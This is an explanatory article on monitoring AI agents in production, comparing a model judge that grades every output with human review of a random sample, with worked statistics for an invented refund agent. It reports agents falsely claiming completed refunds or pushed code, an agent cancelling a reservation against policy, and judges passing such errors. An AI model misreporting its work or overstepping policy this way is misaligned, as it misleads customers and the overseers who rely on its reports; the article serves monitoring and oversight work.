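# Checking AI Agents in Production: A Model Judge on Every Output or a Random Sample Reviewed by People

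## What it means to check every output of an agent

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to handle requests, for example by looking up records, changing them and writing to people. Companies use agents for refunds, bookings, insurance claims and program code. Once an agent serves real customers, the company needs to know when it makes mistakes. The two main ways to find out are to have people review a random sample of the agent's outputs or to have a second language model, called a judge, grade every output. An output is whatever the agent delivers for one request, including any change it made in other systems. The judge is instructed to decide whether each output is correct. It flags the outputs it finds wrong and passes the rest.

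Checking every output is a way to look for individual errors, such as one customer's missing refund, while reviewing a random sample is a way to estimate how often the agent is wrong. Because the sampled outputs are chosen by chance, with known probabilities, people can use them to estimate the error rate for all outputs, including those nobody read, within a margin of error. The sample is little help in finding the individual errors, though. If people review one output in fifty, they never see the other forty-nine, and the output about the missing refund is probably among those.

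A model judge gives every output a verdict, but the verdict may be wrong. The number of flags isn't a direct count of the agent's errors, because it includes correct outputs that the judge flagged by mistake. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes the extreme case of a judge that calls every response correct, which yields a score of 100% whatever the true accuracy. The paper also gives a statistical correction for the overall score, but it doesn't correct individual verdicts.

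### What makes an agent's output wrong

With a chatbot that answers questions, the text is the whole output, and someone who knows the subject can grade it by reading. With an agent the text may be the least important part. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents before release, separates the transcript from the outcome. The transcript may end with a message that the flight is booked. The outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. (The transcript is one name for the trace, the record of the steps, tool calls and results that led to an output; "trajectory" is another.)

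An agent can report success when it has failed, which Advani (2026) calls false success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* analyzes 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, a public test in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. The agents failed in 1,730 runs. In 45% of the airline failures and 47% of the retail failures, the agent's last message claimed a completed action, such as a refund to the customer's card, that the system's records contradicted. This happened in only 3% of the telecom failures. The difference may be because the simulated telecom customer can also check the state of the system, though Advani wants more test environments before calling this the cause. Advani classified the closing messages by word patterns, which agreed with human readers in 91.5% of 200 checked cases.

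Coding agents do something similar. In one case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), an agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the code and reported "Done". But it had pushed to a new branch in the main repository, while the pull request it was supposed to update tracked a branch in the contributor's copy of the repository. The agent had done the steps it reported, but the person who asked for the work had not received it.

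The problems so far concern the outcome, the state of the world that the agent leaves behind. An agent can also reach the right outcome by the wrong steps, or do what the customer asked when the company's policy forbids it. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) describes an airline customer who asked to cancel a reservation that the policy did not allow anyone to cancel. The agent canceled it, the chat ended politely, and the judge in Im's experiment passed the episode.

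Two agents can produce identical final records even when one of them got a step wrong. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two bank agents that file the same dispute over an unauthorized payment. Only one tells the customer that the bank needs written confirmation and where to send it, as a US banking rule requires in that case. The filed dispute doesn't show the other agent's omission, so a reviewer has to read the trace to find it.

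An agent's measured error rate can be much higher when the check covers its process as well as its outcome. Yu and colleagues ran seven models on 120 customer-service tasks in regulated industries and graded outcome and process separately. Of the 840 runs, 69.3% reached the right outcome and 13.8% passed on both counts, so four in five of the apparently successful runs broke some process requirement. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) applied several checks to an older customer-service test, including whether the agent's actions followed the policy and, separately, whether its statements about the policy were accurate. They found violations in 27% to 78% of the reported successes, depending on the model and the setting.

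Those percentages probably shouldn't be read as rates of harm. In both studies a language model did part of the grading, and in *CXBench* a single failed finding fails the run, however minor it is. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports hundreds of very minor violations in which an agent wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message, against its instructions, which need not change anything in the database. The organisation has to decide whether that makes an output wrong before anyone starts grading. The same 840 runs give a success rate of 69% or 14% depending on that decision, a larger difference than those at issue in most arguments about judges and samples.

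Sometimes there is not enough evidence to tell whether an agent did its job. *AgentEval* (Gao, 2026) opens with the example of a refund agent that reports success, and asks whether money moved exactly once. It allows three answers for each obligation: the agent satisfied it, the agent violated it, or the question is unresolved. In a small experiment with 30 completed runs, 23 were graded satisfied, two violated and five unresolved. A company that keeps thin records will have more unresolved runs, and neither a model judge nor a person can grade those properly from the trace alone.

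### What code can settle

A program can catch some errors without a model judge or a human reviewer, for example by running a piece of software's tests or looking in the database for a refund. The benchmarks work this way. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), the predecessor of tau2-bench, compares the database at the end of each conversation with a goal state that people wrote for the task. As *Counsel* (2026) notes, it also checks what the agent told the customer, such as the price they must pay. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) does the same for 507 business cases. Its database comparison catches refunds to ineligible customers, changes to the wrong order and duplicate support tickets. Further checks cover what a database cannot show, such as whether the agent disclosed a hotel's confidential classification.

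A live service has no goal state to check against, because nobody has worked out the right answer to a new request, but it can use narrower rules. Im tested one of the simplest, which compares whether a task should have changed the database with whether a change occurred. In a benchmark, the answer key shows whether a change was due, but a company would have to specify this for each type of request. Of the 120 episodes that human reviewers labelled, they confirmed 11 in which the agent made a forbidden change, and the rule caught all 11. The judge approved 10 or 11 of them, depending on how much of the conversation it received, and a judge built on a stronger model approved 6.

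The perfect score is less impressive because the definition of those 11 cases included a change that the task did not call for. The rule caught 24 of all 53 episodes in which the reviewers found that the agent had wrongly changed the data or wrongly left it unchanged. It cannot detect a refund of the wrong amount, for example. But it costs almost nothing to run, needs no model, and found errors that the judge missed.

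Checks written in code also make mistakes, but they tend to fail good runs rather than pass bad ones. Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, had experts review 112 runs that tau2-bench's retail checks had graded. Eleven grades were wrong, with eight good runs failed and three bad runs passed. In one of the good runs, a customer cancelled two reservations and asked what the remaining flights cost. The agent correctly answered $708, but the check failed the run because the reply did not contain "1628", a total that included the cancelled flights. In one of the bad runs, a customer wanted to return two orders, and the agent transferred the customer to a human colleague without returning anything. The run passed because the check expected no change to the database and there was none.

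Rules are even more often too strict for agents that operate web browsers. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) found that the official rules of several benchmarks recognised only 55.9% of the runs that experts considered successful. A rule written around one expected solution rejects other valid solutions. Anthropic mentions a model that failed a flight-booking task as written because it had found a loophole in the policy that gave the customer a better result.

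It seems sensible to check outputs with code first. Vaghasiya and colleagues built a grader in which programs check every fact they can, and a judge then assesses the rest, such as the quality of an explanation. The judge cannot overrule a failed check. This grader agreed with experts on 401 of 420 runs, and it was too strict in all 19 disagreements. The team wrote the tasks with such checks in mind, so a company should expect weaker results on its own traffic. Still, a company only needs to choose between a judge and human reviewers for questions that code cannot settle, such as whether the agent understood the request, whether it described the policy accurately, and whether an exception applied.

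### The measures and their names

A human label is a person's judgment of whether an output is right or wrong. Measured against these labels, the agent's error rate is the share of all its outputs that are wrong. The judge's detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that it flags. Neither of the judge's rates determines the other. For example, a judge that flags every output has a detection rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of 100%.

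The research literature uses other names, taken from statistics, whose meanings depend on which result of a yes-or-no test counts as "positive." For Advani's detectors of false success, the positive case is a wrong output, as a reader looking for errors would assume. Lee and colleagues, Lù and colleagues, and many others count a correct output as positive.

| Measure | Name if a correct output is the positive case | Name if a wrong output is the positive case |
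|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | specificity | recall, or sensitivity |
| False-alarm rate | 1 − recall | 1 − specificity |
| Share of passed outputs that are correct | precision | negative predictive value |
| Share of flagged outputs that are wrong | negative predictive value | precision |

*To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tests judges on 292 web-agent runs, of which 32% succeeded, and reports recall of 35% to 65% for one group of judges. Recall here is the share of successful runs that a judge accepted, so these judges wrongly flagged 35% to 65% of the successful runs as failures. They were too strict, but a reader who took recall to mean the share of errors caught would conclude that they missed about half of the errors.

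Precision and recall together do determine the detection rate, provided the paper also gives the share of correct outputs, *s*:

detection rate = 1 − [*s* × recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision] ÷ (1 − *s*)

The bracket is the share of all outputs that are wrong but passed anyway. Dividing it by the share that are wrong gives the proportion of errors missed. Another judge in the same comparison, a small model called Kev-4B, had a precision of 65.3% and a recall of 88.0%. With *s* at 0.32, its detection rate is about 78% and its false-alarm rate about 12%. Precision also depends on the mix of outputs. The same judge would have much higher precision on an agent that nearly always succeeds, because there would be fewer wrong outputs to let through. A precision figure from a paper is therefore a poor guide to the judge's precision on a company's own agent.

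Any of these shares is an estimate when it comes from a sample. A confidence interval is a range around the estimate, computed so that over repeated samples it contains the true value a stated share of the time, usually 95%. Im found that the judge and the benchmark's own scoring agreed on 56.2% of runs, with a 95% interval from 49.6% to 62.7%. The interval accounts for chance differences between samples but not for mistaken labels, which a larger sample does not correct.

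### An invented agent for comparing the methods

A fixed example makes the methods easier to compare. Suppose an online shop runs an agent that handles refunds, returns and changes to orders. The agent delivers 10,000 outputs a day, and 500 of them are wrong by the shop's written definition, an error rate of 5%. The shop does not know this rate, and finding it is half of the task. A model judge flags 80% of the wrong outputs and 10% of the correct ones. Each verdict from the judge costs $0.02, and each review by a person costs $5.

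All of these figures are hypothetical, chosen for easy arithmetic. The case also assumes that the rates stay the same from day to day. It starts by treating human labels as true, as Lee and colleagues do in their main analysis. This is a simplification, because real reviewers disagree with each other, sometimes a good deal.

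## The case for a model judge on every output

The main reason to judge every output is to find individual errors. People could find them by reading all 10,000 of the shop's outputs, but that would cost $50,000 a day.

Asking customers for feedback doesn't find many of the errors. Fin's *Why an AI-driven Customer Experience Score will replace human-surveyed CSAT* covers companies that use Fin, a customer-service agent, and survey customer satisfaction. They sent a survey after 39% of conversations and customers answered 21% of those surveys, so only 8% of conversations received a score. According to Anthropic, user feedback also skews toward severe problems and rarely explains what went wrong.

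*How to measure the customer experience as AI scales*, from Intercom, the company behind Fin, recommends using AI to score every conversation instead of relying on surveys. It says this covers about five times as many conversations as surveys do for most teams. If both pages describe the same companies, that would be around 40% of conversations, not all of them. Intercom also sells the scoring, and its score measures the customer's experience, which can be good even when the output is wrong.

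### The origin of model judges

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave the method its usual name and tested whether a model could replace people in comparing chatbots. Six models answered 80 questions. GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, then judged which of two answers was better. When ties were excluded, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time, while two human voters agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%, where random choice would give 33%.

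The two advantages of a model judge that the paper names are still the main ones. It can handle far more answers than people can, and it explains its verdicts. When a person's choice differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed them GPT-4's judgment, including its explanation. People called the judgment reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%.

But Zheng and colleagues measured agreement about which answer people prefer, and two people can prefer the same wrong answer. The shop has only one output per request and needs to know whether it is correct. A small test in the same paper comes closer to that question. GPT-4 judged answers to ten math questions, each shown twice with the answers in a different order, and called an incorrect answer correct in 14 of 20 trials. In one case, GPT-4 could solve the problem on its own, but the wrong answer it was shown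 misled it. When the researchers had GPT-4 solve each problem first and then gave it that solution as a reference, the failures fell to 3 of 20. Current models are much better at math than GPT-4 was, but giving the judge something to check the answer against is still a large part of building one for an agent.

### How a production judge works

Building a judge starts with choosing one criterion. Husain and Shankar, who teach AI testing, write in their guide *AI Evals* that the most common mistake is making one judge look for too many kinds of error. They recommend a separate judge for each type of failure, such as not passing the customer to a human colleague when the rules require it. They advise finding these types by reading about 100 real traces, because teams are bad at guessing how their product will fail. For the shop, one criterion might be whether the agent granted a refund that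 the return policy doesn't allow.

When several judges check an output, it passes only if all of them pass it, so their false alarms add up. Five judges that each flag 2% of correct outputs would together flag almost 10% of them, if their mistakes are independent. The 10% false-alarm rate in the shop's case could therefore be the combined result of five fairly careful judges.

The judge also needs the evidence for its criterion. The refund judge needs the customer's request, the order record, the steps in the trace that led to the refund, the result that the payment tool returned, and the policy in force that day. Some of this evidence can go missing without anyone noticing. *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?* (2026) describes a program that prepared agent traces for a judge, keeping the tools' results but dropping every tool call. Agents often put a step's action in the tool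 call, a separate field, and leave the message text empty. As a result, 53 of the 60 steps under review reached the judge blank, and it still returned verdicts.

Irrelevant material can make verdicts worse, so sending the judge everything isn't a good solution. Husain and Shankar suggest removing one piece of evidence at a time and checking whether the verdicts still match human labels. If they do, the judge doesn't need that piece.

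The judge then returns a verdict, usually pass or fail, with a reason. On a scale from 1 to 5, people differ on what separates a 3 from a 4, and they tend to choose the middle when they are unsure. A binary verdict is also easier to check. Langfuse's *writing evaluators*, a guide from a company that sells monitoring software, points out that a team can count how often a judge catches a failure but has no similar way to test whether a score such as 7 was right. The expert whose standard the judge should follow can work the same way. Willison (2024) summarizes Husain's earlier advice to have one expert answer yes or no to whether the AI achieved the desired outcome, and write a critique each time.

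Langfuse recommends asking the judge for its reasoning first and its verdict last. This order improves accuracy because a language model writes its text in sequence, so reasoning that comes after the verdict cannot influence it. Langfuse's guide also suggests including two to four human-labelled examples in the instructions, some passes and some failures. Both Langfuse and Anthropic advise letting the judge answer "unknown" when it lacks information. The shop should send those outputs to a person, since counting them as passes would hide the cases with poor records.

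Finally, the company stores the verdict and the reason with the trace and acts on them. It can alert an engineer if flags suddenly increase, send an output to a person for review, or block it.

### Judging before delivery or afterwards

A judge can stop an error only if it runs before the agent's output takes effect. The same judge can often be set either to block outputs or just to record its verdicts. *llm as a judge*, a documentation page for LiteLLM, a tool that routes requests to models, describes one setting that blocks a response with a low score and another that records the verdict but lets the response through.

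Husain and Shankar use "guardrail" for a check that can block an output and "evaluator" for one that grades it afterwards. A guardrail usually has a few milliseconds to decide, and a false alarm keeps a correct answer from a customer. They would therefore almost never use a slow model judge as a guardrail, though they say it might work on a minority of borderline cases. A blocking judge at the shop would stop 400 wrong outputs a day and hold up 950 correct ones.

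*Output guardrails*, a design record for the UK government's GOV.UK Chat, describes a single call to GPT-4o that checks each answer after the chatbot has written it. The team chose one call partly to save time and computing costs. DoorDash, a delivery company, built a support chatbot for its drivers with an "LLM Guardrail" that checks replies in real time and an "LLM Judge" that monitors quality. According to ZenML's *Building a High-Quality RAG-based Support System with LLM Guardrails and Quality Monitoring*, the system reduced invented statements by 90% and severe compliance problems by 99%. These figures are DoorDash's own and cover the whole system, including a process for improving the chatbot, so the guardrail's contribution is unclear.

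Checking an agent's final reply can be too late. By the time the shop's agent writes that it has refunded $60, it has already called the payment system. To prevent a wrong refund, a judge has to run between the agent's decision and the tool call, without knowing what happens next. The judges in *Counsel* work under this restriction, seeing only what the agent could see at each step and what it then did.

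Later events can help a judge recognise an error. *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?* compared one judge's results on the complete trace with its results on only the part up to the step in question. With the complete trace, the judge flagged 15 more of the steps with errors and only 2 more of the correct steps. The missing tool calls affected both versions, so the gain may differ in a working system. Still, a blocking judge probably makes sense only for actions that are expensive or hard to reverse, such as large refunds, with the rest graded afterwards. A judge that finds a missing refund the same evening is useful because the shop can send the money the next day.

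### Judges that gather their own evidence

Most judges decide from a fixed packet of text. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) writes this as ŷ = J(*x*, *C*), where *x* is the output with its trace, *C* is the rest of the material supplied, and ŷ is the verdict. If the packet doesn't show whether a refund exists, for example, the judge can only guess or answer "unknown."

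An agentic judge can look for the missing evidence. It starts with the same packet, chooses a check and runs it, then uses all the evidence it has so far to choose another check or give its verdict. Suppose the shop's agent reports a full refund on a $60 order. The judge looks up the payment and finds a refund of $40. It then searches the policy for a rule that would justify keeping $20, finds none, and flags the output.

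The checks can follow a fixed order or depend on earlier results. The survey's definition of agentic judging excludes asking several copies of a judge for an overall score and taking a vote, because the copies add no evidence and don't examine one another's findings. Among the 34 judges with tools that the survey classified in detail, running code and searching were the most common ways to get evidence. In the survey's earlier version, You and colleagues describe the change as a move from intuition to execution, because a judge without tools tends to assess how correct an answer looks.

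It is less clear how much accuracy this adds. In their survey, You et al. compared five agentic judges on three benchmarks and found uneven gains. Those benchmarks mostly concern preferences between answers, so they may understate the benefit of looking up a refund, and You et al. call for tests of that ability in particular. If a judge works in stages, with each passing its findings to the next, a mistake in the first stage limits all the later ones. The extra checks also take time and money. A judge with access to a live payment system should be able to read records but not change them.

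An agentic judge is most useful when the right check depends on the case, since ordinary code can do a fixed lookup more cheaply.

### What full coverage finds

On an average day, the shop's judge produces these results:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Correct outputs | 950 | 8,550 | 9,500 |
| Total | 1,350 | 8,650 | 10,000 |

The judge flags 1,350 outputs, of which 400 are real errors and 950 are false alarms. It misses another 100 errors. Although the judge detects 80% of the errors, only about 30% of its flags are right, because correct outputs are so much more common than wrong ones. Only 1.2% of the outputs that pass are wrong, compared with 5% of all outputs.

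Judging every output costs $200 a day. The same money would pay for 40 human reviews, which would find about two errors. Somebody still has to separate the 400 errors the judge flags from its false alarms, but a supporter of judges would say that the shop can now find four in five of the errors by looking through 1,350 outputs instead of 10,000.

Full coverage matters more for rare failures. Suppose one output in 2,000, or five a day, sends a refund to the wrong customer's card. People who review a random sample of one output in fifty, or 200 a day, will see one such case every ten days on average. A judge that detects 80% of these cases flags four a day. They are hard to spot among 1,350 flags, but the shop can use the judge's stored reasons to group similar cases.

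The 80% is an average over all errors, so a judge can still miss one type almost completely. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that the judge built into a food-ordering agent caught well under a quarter of the systematic problems that human reviewers confirmed. The judge's instructions covered the customer's intent, the brand's tone and personalization, so some of the problems may have been outside those instructions.

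Judging every output also lets the shop compare small groups of customers. If 2% of its requests come from one country, the judge grades 200 of them a day, while the random sample contains about four. At the agent's usual error rate of 5%, the judge would flag about 27 of the 200. If the agent is wrong 15% of the time for these customers, the judge would flag about 41, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce. Four reviewed outputs are too few to show such a difference. But the judge would also flag about 40 if the agent made no extra mistakes and the judge's false-alarm rate for this group were 17% instead of 10%, perhaps because the customers write in another language. Someone has to read some of the flagged outputs to find out whether the agent or the judge is making the extra mistakes.

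The argument is probably strongest when the error rate changes suddenly. If requests arrive evenly through the day, the judge normally flags about 169 of 1,250 outputs in three hours, give or take 12 by chance. If a faulty update doubled the agent's error rate to 10%, the judge would flag about 213. The random sample would include 25 of those 1,250 outputs, and the expected number of wrong ones would rise from just over one to two or three, which nobody could distinguish from chance. Reviewers would need about a day of sampling to see the change clearly.

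A model judge can detect a rise in an agent's errors after an update without being very accurate, as long as it makes mistakes at the same rate before and after, because its usual false alarms then occur in both periods. If the update also changed how the agent writes, the judge could flag more outputs even if the agent made no more errors.

### A ready-made judge

A common objection to judging every output is the price. Broekhuizen, Karkhanis and Trivedy (2026), in *Introducing LangSmith Tuned Evaluators, starting with Perceived Error*, argue that companies have had to choose between accurate judges too expensive to run on everything and cheaper ones they couldn't trust. As a result, many grade only a small sample of conversations and may miss the bad ones. The three work at LangChain, whose LangSmith service stores and analyzes agents' traces. In August 2026, LangChain introduced a judge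 built on a smaller model that it had trained on labelled traces to judge a single criterion.

LangChain, the vendor, says this judge outperformed every frontier model in its own benchmark and cut the cost of grading by 82%, or by as much as 98% for some early customers. An 82% saving would reduce the shop's bill from $200 to $36 a day. The text of the announcement gives neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate. An engineer at Vanta, one of the early customers, says the company used the judge as a safety net while it built evaluators for its own business.

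The product also doesn't check every output. It checks a conversation only after the customer and the agent have had at least two exchanges and the conversation has been inactive for a period, and the result can take another 12 hours. The shop might therefore not learn until the next morning that an update made at noon was faulty.

The criterion is also narrower than correctness. According to LangChain's documentation, which still labels the product a beta, the judge returns "true" when the user appears to think the agent made an error, for example by correcting the agent or repeating a request. A customer who believes a false message about a refund has no reason to do either, so the judge would probably miss that error.

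## The case for a random sample reviewed by people

A random sample can include errors that no customer notices and no judge recognises. If the shop's agent falsely claims to have sent a refund, that output is as likely to be sampled as any other, and a reviewer who checks the payment record will count it as an error.

The sample gives an unbiased estimate of the error rate, meaning one that is right on average over many samples. If every output has the same chance of selection and 5% of all outputs are wrong, then on average 5% of the selected ones are wrong too. This holds whichever outputs are wrong, whatever the cause, and whichever model produced them. The shop has to trust only the random draw and its reviewers, though reviewers also make mistakes.

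The judge's flags can't replace this estimate. Having the judge grade ten times as many outputs would only measure its 13.5% flag rate more precisely. To estimate the 5% of outputs that are wrong from that rate, the shop would still need human labels to measure the judge's mistakes.

### How precise the estimate is

Any single sample can be too high or too low by chance. The typical size of this error is the standard error, where *p* is the error rate and *n* is the number of reviews:

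standard error = √[*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*]

Suppose people at the shop review 200 of the day's 10,000 outputs, at a cost of $1,000. They find about 10 errors, which gives an estimated error rate of 5% with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points.

The usual 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, here 2.0% to 8.0%. It works badly when errors are few. With one error in 200 reviews, it would run from −0.5% to 1.5%, and an error rate can't be negative. NIST's *Confidence intervals*, a page in the US standards institute's statistics handbook, explains the Wilson method, which avoids this problem. It considers each possible true rate, works out the standard error at that rate, and keeps the rate if the observed share lies within 1.96 standard errors of it. The limits of the rates it keeps are:

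[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

In this formula, *p* is the observed share and *z* is 1.96. After one day, ten errors in 200 reviews give an interval of 2.7% to 9.0%, so the shop can't tell whether one output in 37 is wrong or one in 11. After a week, it has 1,400 reviews and about 70 errors, and the interval narrows to 4.0% to 6.3%. Halving the width takes about four times as many reviews.

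The precision of a random sample depends very little on the total number of outputs. A sample of 200 has a standard error of 1.53 percentage points if it comes from 10,000 outputs and 1.54 if it comes from a million. The PCAOB, the US body that oversees company auditors, says in its audit sampling standard, *AS 2315*, that population size has "virtually no effect" on sample size unless the population is very small. If the shop's traffic grew a hundredfold, the judge's daily bill would rise from $200 to $20,000, while $1,000 of human review would measure the error rate about as precisely as before.

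YouTube uses sampling on a much larger scale to estimate what share of all views go to videos that break its rules. YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* explains that the company sends a sample of videos to human reviewers. *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021), a review that Google paid for, reports a rate of 0.18% for early 2021, give or take 0.01 percentage points. That precision took hundreds of thousands of sampled views per quarter. At a rate of 0.18%, a sample of 200 views would contain no violations about 70% of the time.

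However precise the estimate, the shop's reviewers find only about 10 of the day's 500 errors, or 2%.

### Drawing the sample

The simplest method is to give every output a 2% chance of selection. When a request arrives, a program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and marks the request for review if the number is below 0.02. The sample size varies, usually between about 170 and 230 a day, so the shop divides the number of errors by the number of reviews that day.

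Sampling from the requests received is safer than sampling from the outputs delivered, because a list of finished outputs won't include a request if the agent crashed before delivering anything. The PCAOB similarly warns auditors that they can't discover missing entries in an account by sampling the entries that are there.

Reviewers also shouldn't swap a difficult output for an easier one. The PCAOB tells auditors testing whether a company follows its own controls to ordinarily count a selected item they can't examine as a failure. The shop could do the same when its records don't have enough information to settle a case, or it could report the error rate with and without unresolved cases counted as errors. With 10 errors and 6 unresolved outputs among 200, the estimate would range from 5% to 8%. Reviewers should also check outputs that customers complained about, but keep them on a separate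 list, because adding them to the sample would inflate the error rate.

The chances of selection don't have to be equal, as long as the shop knows them. It could review 2% of ordinary requests and 10% of large refunds, then count each reviewed ordinary request as 50 outputs and each reviewed refund as 10. Sampling groups at different rates can also make the estimate more precise. In Barnett's example, 5% of people support a policy in a group making up nine-tenths of the population, and 50% support it in the remaining tenth. A simple random sample of 200 people has a margin of error of 4.1 percentage points. Taking 160 people from the large group and 40 from the small one, and weighting the results by the groups' true sizes, reduces the margin to 3.4 points. A simple random sample would need about 280 people to match that. YouTube groups its outputs by the scores of an automated classifier,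 but the shop could also use the type of request or the amount of money.

### Whole sessions or single outputs

One customer session can contain several outputs, such as an order change followed by a return and a refund. The shop can sample individual outputs or whole sessions. Reviewing whole sessions takes less time per output, because the reviewer reads the conversation once. But outputs from the same session tend to go wrong together. If the agent opens the wrong order at the start, everything it does afterwards may be wrong.

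The statistician Leslie Kish's design effect measures the resulting loss of precision. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on testing language models, gives the formula, in which *m* is the average number of reviewed outputs per session:

design effect = 1 + *ρ* × (*m* − 1)

The correlation *ρ* is 0 if outputs in the same session are no more alike than outputs from different sessions, and 1 if each session's outputs are either all correct or all wrong. The effective sample size is the number of reviews divided by the design effect.

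If each session has four outputs and *ρ* is 0.3, the design effect is 1.9, so 200 outputs from 50 sessions give only about as much precision as 105 outputs selected one at a time. The standard error rises from 1.5 to 2.1 points. *A note on Wilson coverage intervals for proportions estimated from complex samples* extends the Wilson method to such cases, and with an effective sample of 105 the interval widens to between 2.2% and 11.0%. Reviewing whole sessions would have to cut the cost per output by almost half to make up for the lost precision.

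The loss can be much larger. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software package for analysing model tests, cites work in which the corrected standard error was more than three times the uncorrected one. A threefold increase is like losing eight-ninths of the sample. The shop doesn't have to guess *ρ*, since *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula for calculating the corrected standard error from the results. The formula adds a term for every pair of outputs in the same session, and the term is positive when both outputs are right or both are wrong.

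With too few sessions, this correction tends to produce intervals that are too narrow. *GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50 clusters, which here means sessions. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against standard errors of this kind for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points.

If the shop selects outputs one at a time, it can estimate the day's error rate without correcting for the similarity between outputs in the same session. Selecting whole sessions makes that estimate less precise, but it lets the shop estimate how many customers are affected, which it can't do from single outputs. With four outputs per session and an error rate of 5%, about 19% of sessions contain an error if errors occur independently, but only 5% do if all four outputs always fail together.

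### Rare failures and small changes

A sample without errors doesn't prove that the other outputs have none. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* reviews is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so after *n* reviews without an error, the 95% upper limit for the error rate is about 3/*n*. For 200 reviews the limit is 1.5%, or 150 wrong outputs a day at the shop.

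Drug researchers call this the rule of three and use it when no patient in a trial has had a particular side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also works for subgroups such as older patients, with *n* as the number of patients in the subgroup. It adds that the rule can make unobserved side effects look more common than they are, because 3/*n* is an upper limit and the true rate may be far lower. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects before trusting a count of zero. Similarly, if a model judge flags nothing, the shop can't set an upper limit on the failure rate unless it knows how often the judge detects that failure.

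By the same calculation, if a failure occurs once in 10,000 outputs, the shop needs about 30,000 reviews to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At 200 reviews a day, this takes 150 days, during which about 150 such failures will have happened.

To detect a rise in the error rate from *p*₀ to *p*₁, the shop can use a formula from NIST's *Sample sizes required*:

*n* = [(1.645 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]²

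The value 1.645 limits the chance of reporting a rise when there is none to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Detecting a rise from 5% to 8% takes about 380 reviews, or about 415 with a correction that NIST also describes. But the formula assumes the old rate of 5% is exact. If that rate is also estimated from a sample, the shop needs about 830 reviews from before the change and 830 from after it.

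The table applies these calculations to the shop, again treating the old rate as known.

| Purpose | Reviews | Days at 200 a day | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice a rise from 5% to 10% | 150 | 1 | $750 |
| Notice a rise from 5% to 8% | 380 | 2 | $1,900 |
| Notice a rise from 5% to 6% | 3,100 | 16 | $15,500 |
| Estimate a rate of 5% to within 1 point | 1,800 | 9 | $9,000 |
| See a failure that occurs once in 2,000 outputs | 6,000 | 30 | $30,000 |
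| See a failure that occurs once in 10,000 outputs | 30,000 | 150 | $150,000 |

Random review is an affordable way to measure how often a common error occurs and to notice large changes in that rate. It is a poor way to find rare failures, and if a rare failure could do serious harm, it isn't reasonable to wait for it to appear in the sample.

Estimating a separate error rate for each group of outputs also takes more reviews, because the precision of each estimate depends on how many outputs from that group people review. When Medicare, the US program that pays for health care mainly for older people, measured how often it paid claims wrongly, an early sample of about 6,000 claims was enough for a national rate but not for rates by contractor or type of service, according to CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. The current measurement program normally reviews about 37,500 claims a year, according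 to CMS's introduction to it. The shop would need 1,000 reviews instead of 200 to estimate an error rate for each of five types of request as precisely as it estimates its daily rate.

### How auditors and factories choose a sample size

To test whether a company follows one of its controls, such as requiring approval for payments, an auditor bases the sample size on the highest tolerable failure rate, the acceptable risk of trusting a control that fails more often than that, and the expected failure rate. In an example from the PCAOB, the tolerable rate is 5% and the auditor checks 60 items. The risk that the true failure rate exceeds 5% may be acceptably low if the auditor finds no failures, but it may be too high if there are two or more.

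If the true failure rate were 5%, a sample of 60 would contain no failures only 4.6% of the time. It would contain one or none 19% of the time, so a sample with one failure is weaker evidence that the rate is below 5%. To allow for one failure and keep that chance to 5%, the auditor needs 93 items.

The shop could use the same test before giving its agent more freedom. Requiring 60 outputs without an error would cost only $300, but a good agent, with an error rate of 1%, would fail 45% of the time. If the shop reviewed 93 outputs and allowed one error, that agent would fail 24% of the time.

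Auditors examine some items individually, such as those large enough to make the accounts materially wrong by themselves, and sample from the rest. The shop could similarly review every refund above a certain amount and sample from the others.

Factories use a related method, acceptance sampling, to decide whether to accept a batch of goods. In one kind of plan described by ASTM, a standards organisation, inspectors remove only the defective items found in the sample if the batch passes. If it fails, they check the whole batch and remove every defective item.

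Suppose 300 of the shop's daily outputs are large refunds. People review 60 of them at random, and if they find even one error, they review the other 240 too. With 15 wrong refunds among the 300, the sample would miss them all on only 3% of days. With four, it would miss them all on 41% of days, so an average of 1.6 wrong refunds a day would remain. That is the highest the average can get, because with more errors the reviewers would check the whole batch more often. The shop can therefore keep the average below two a day however unreliable the agent is, provided that reviewers recognise every error and the shop can still correct it. This becomes expensive with a poor agent, because at an error rate of 5% people would review all 300 refunds almost every day, for $1,500 each time.

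### Finding new kinds of failure

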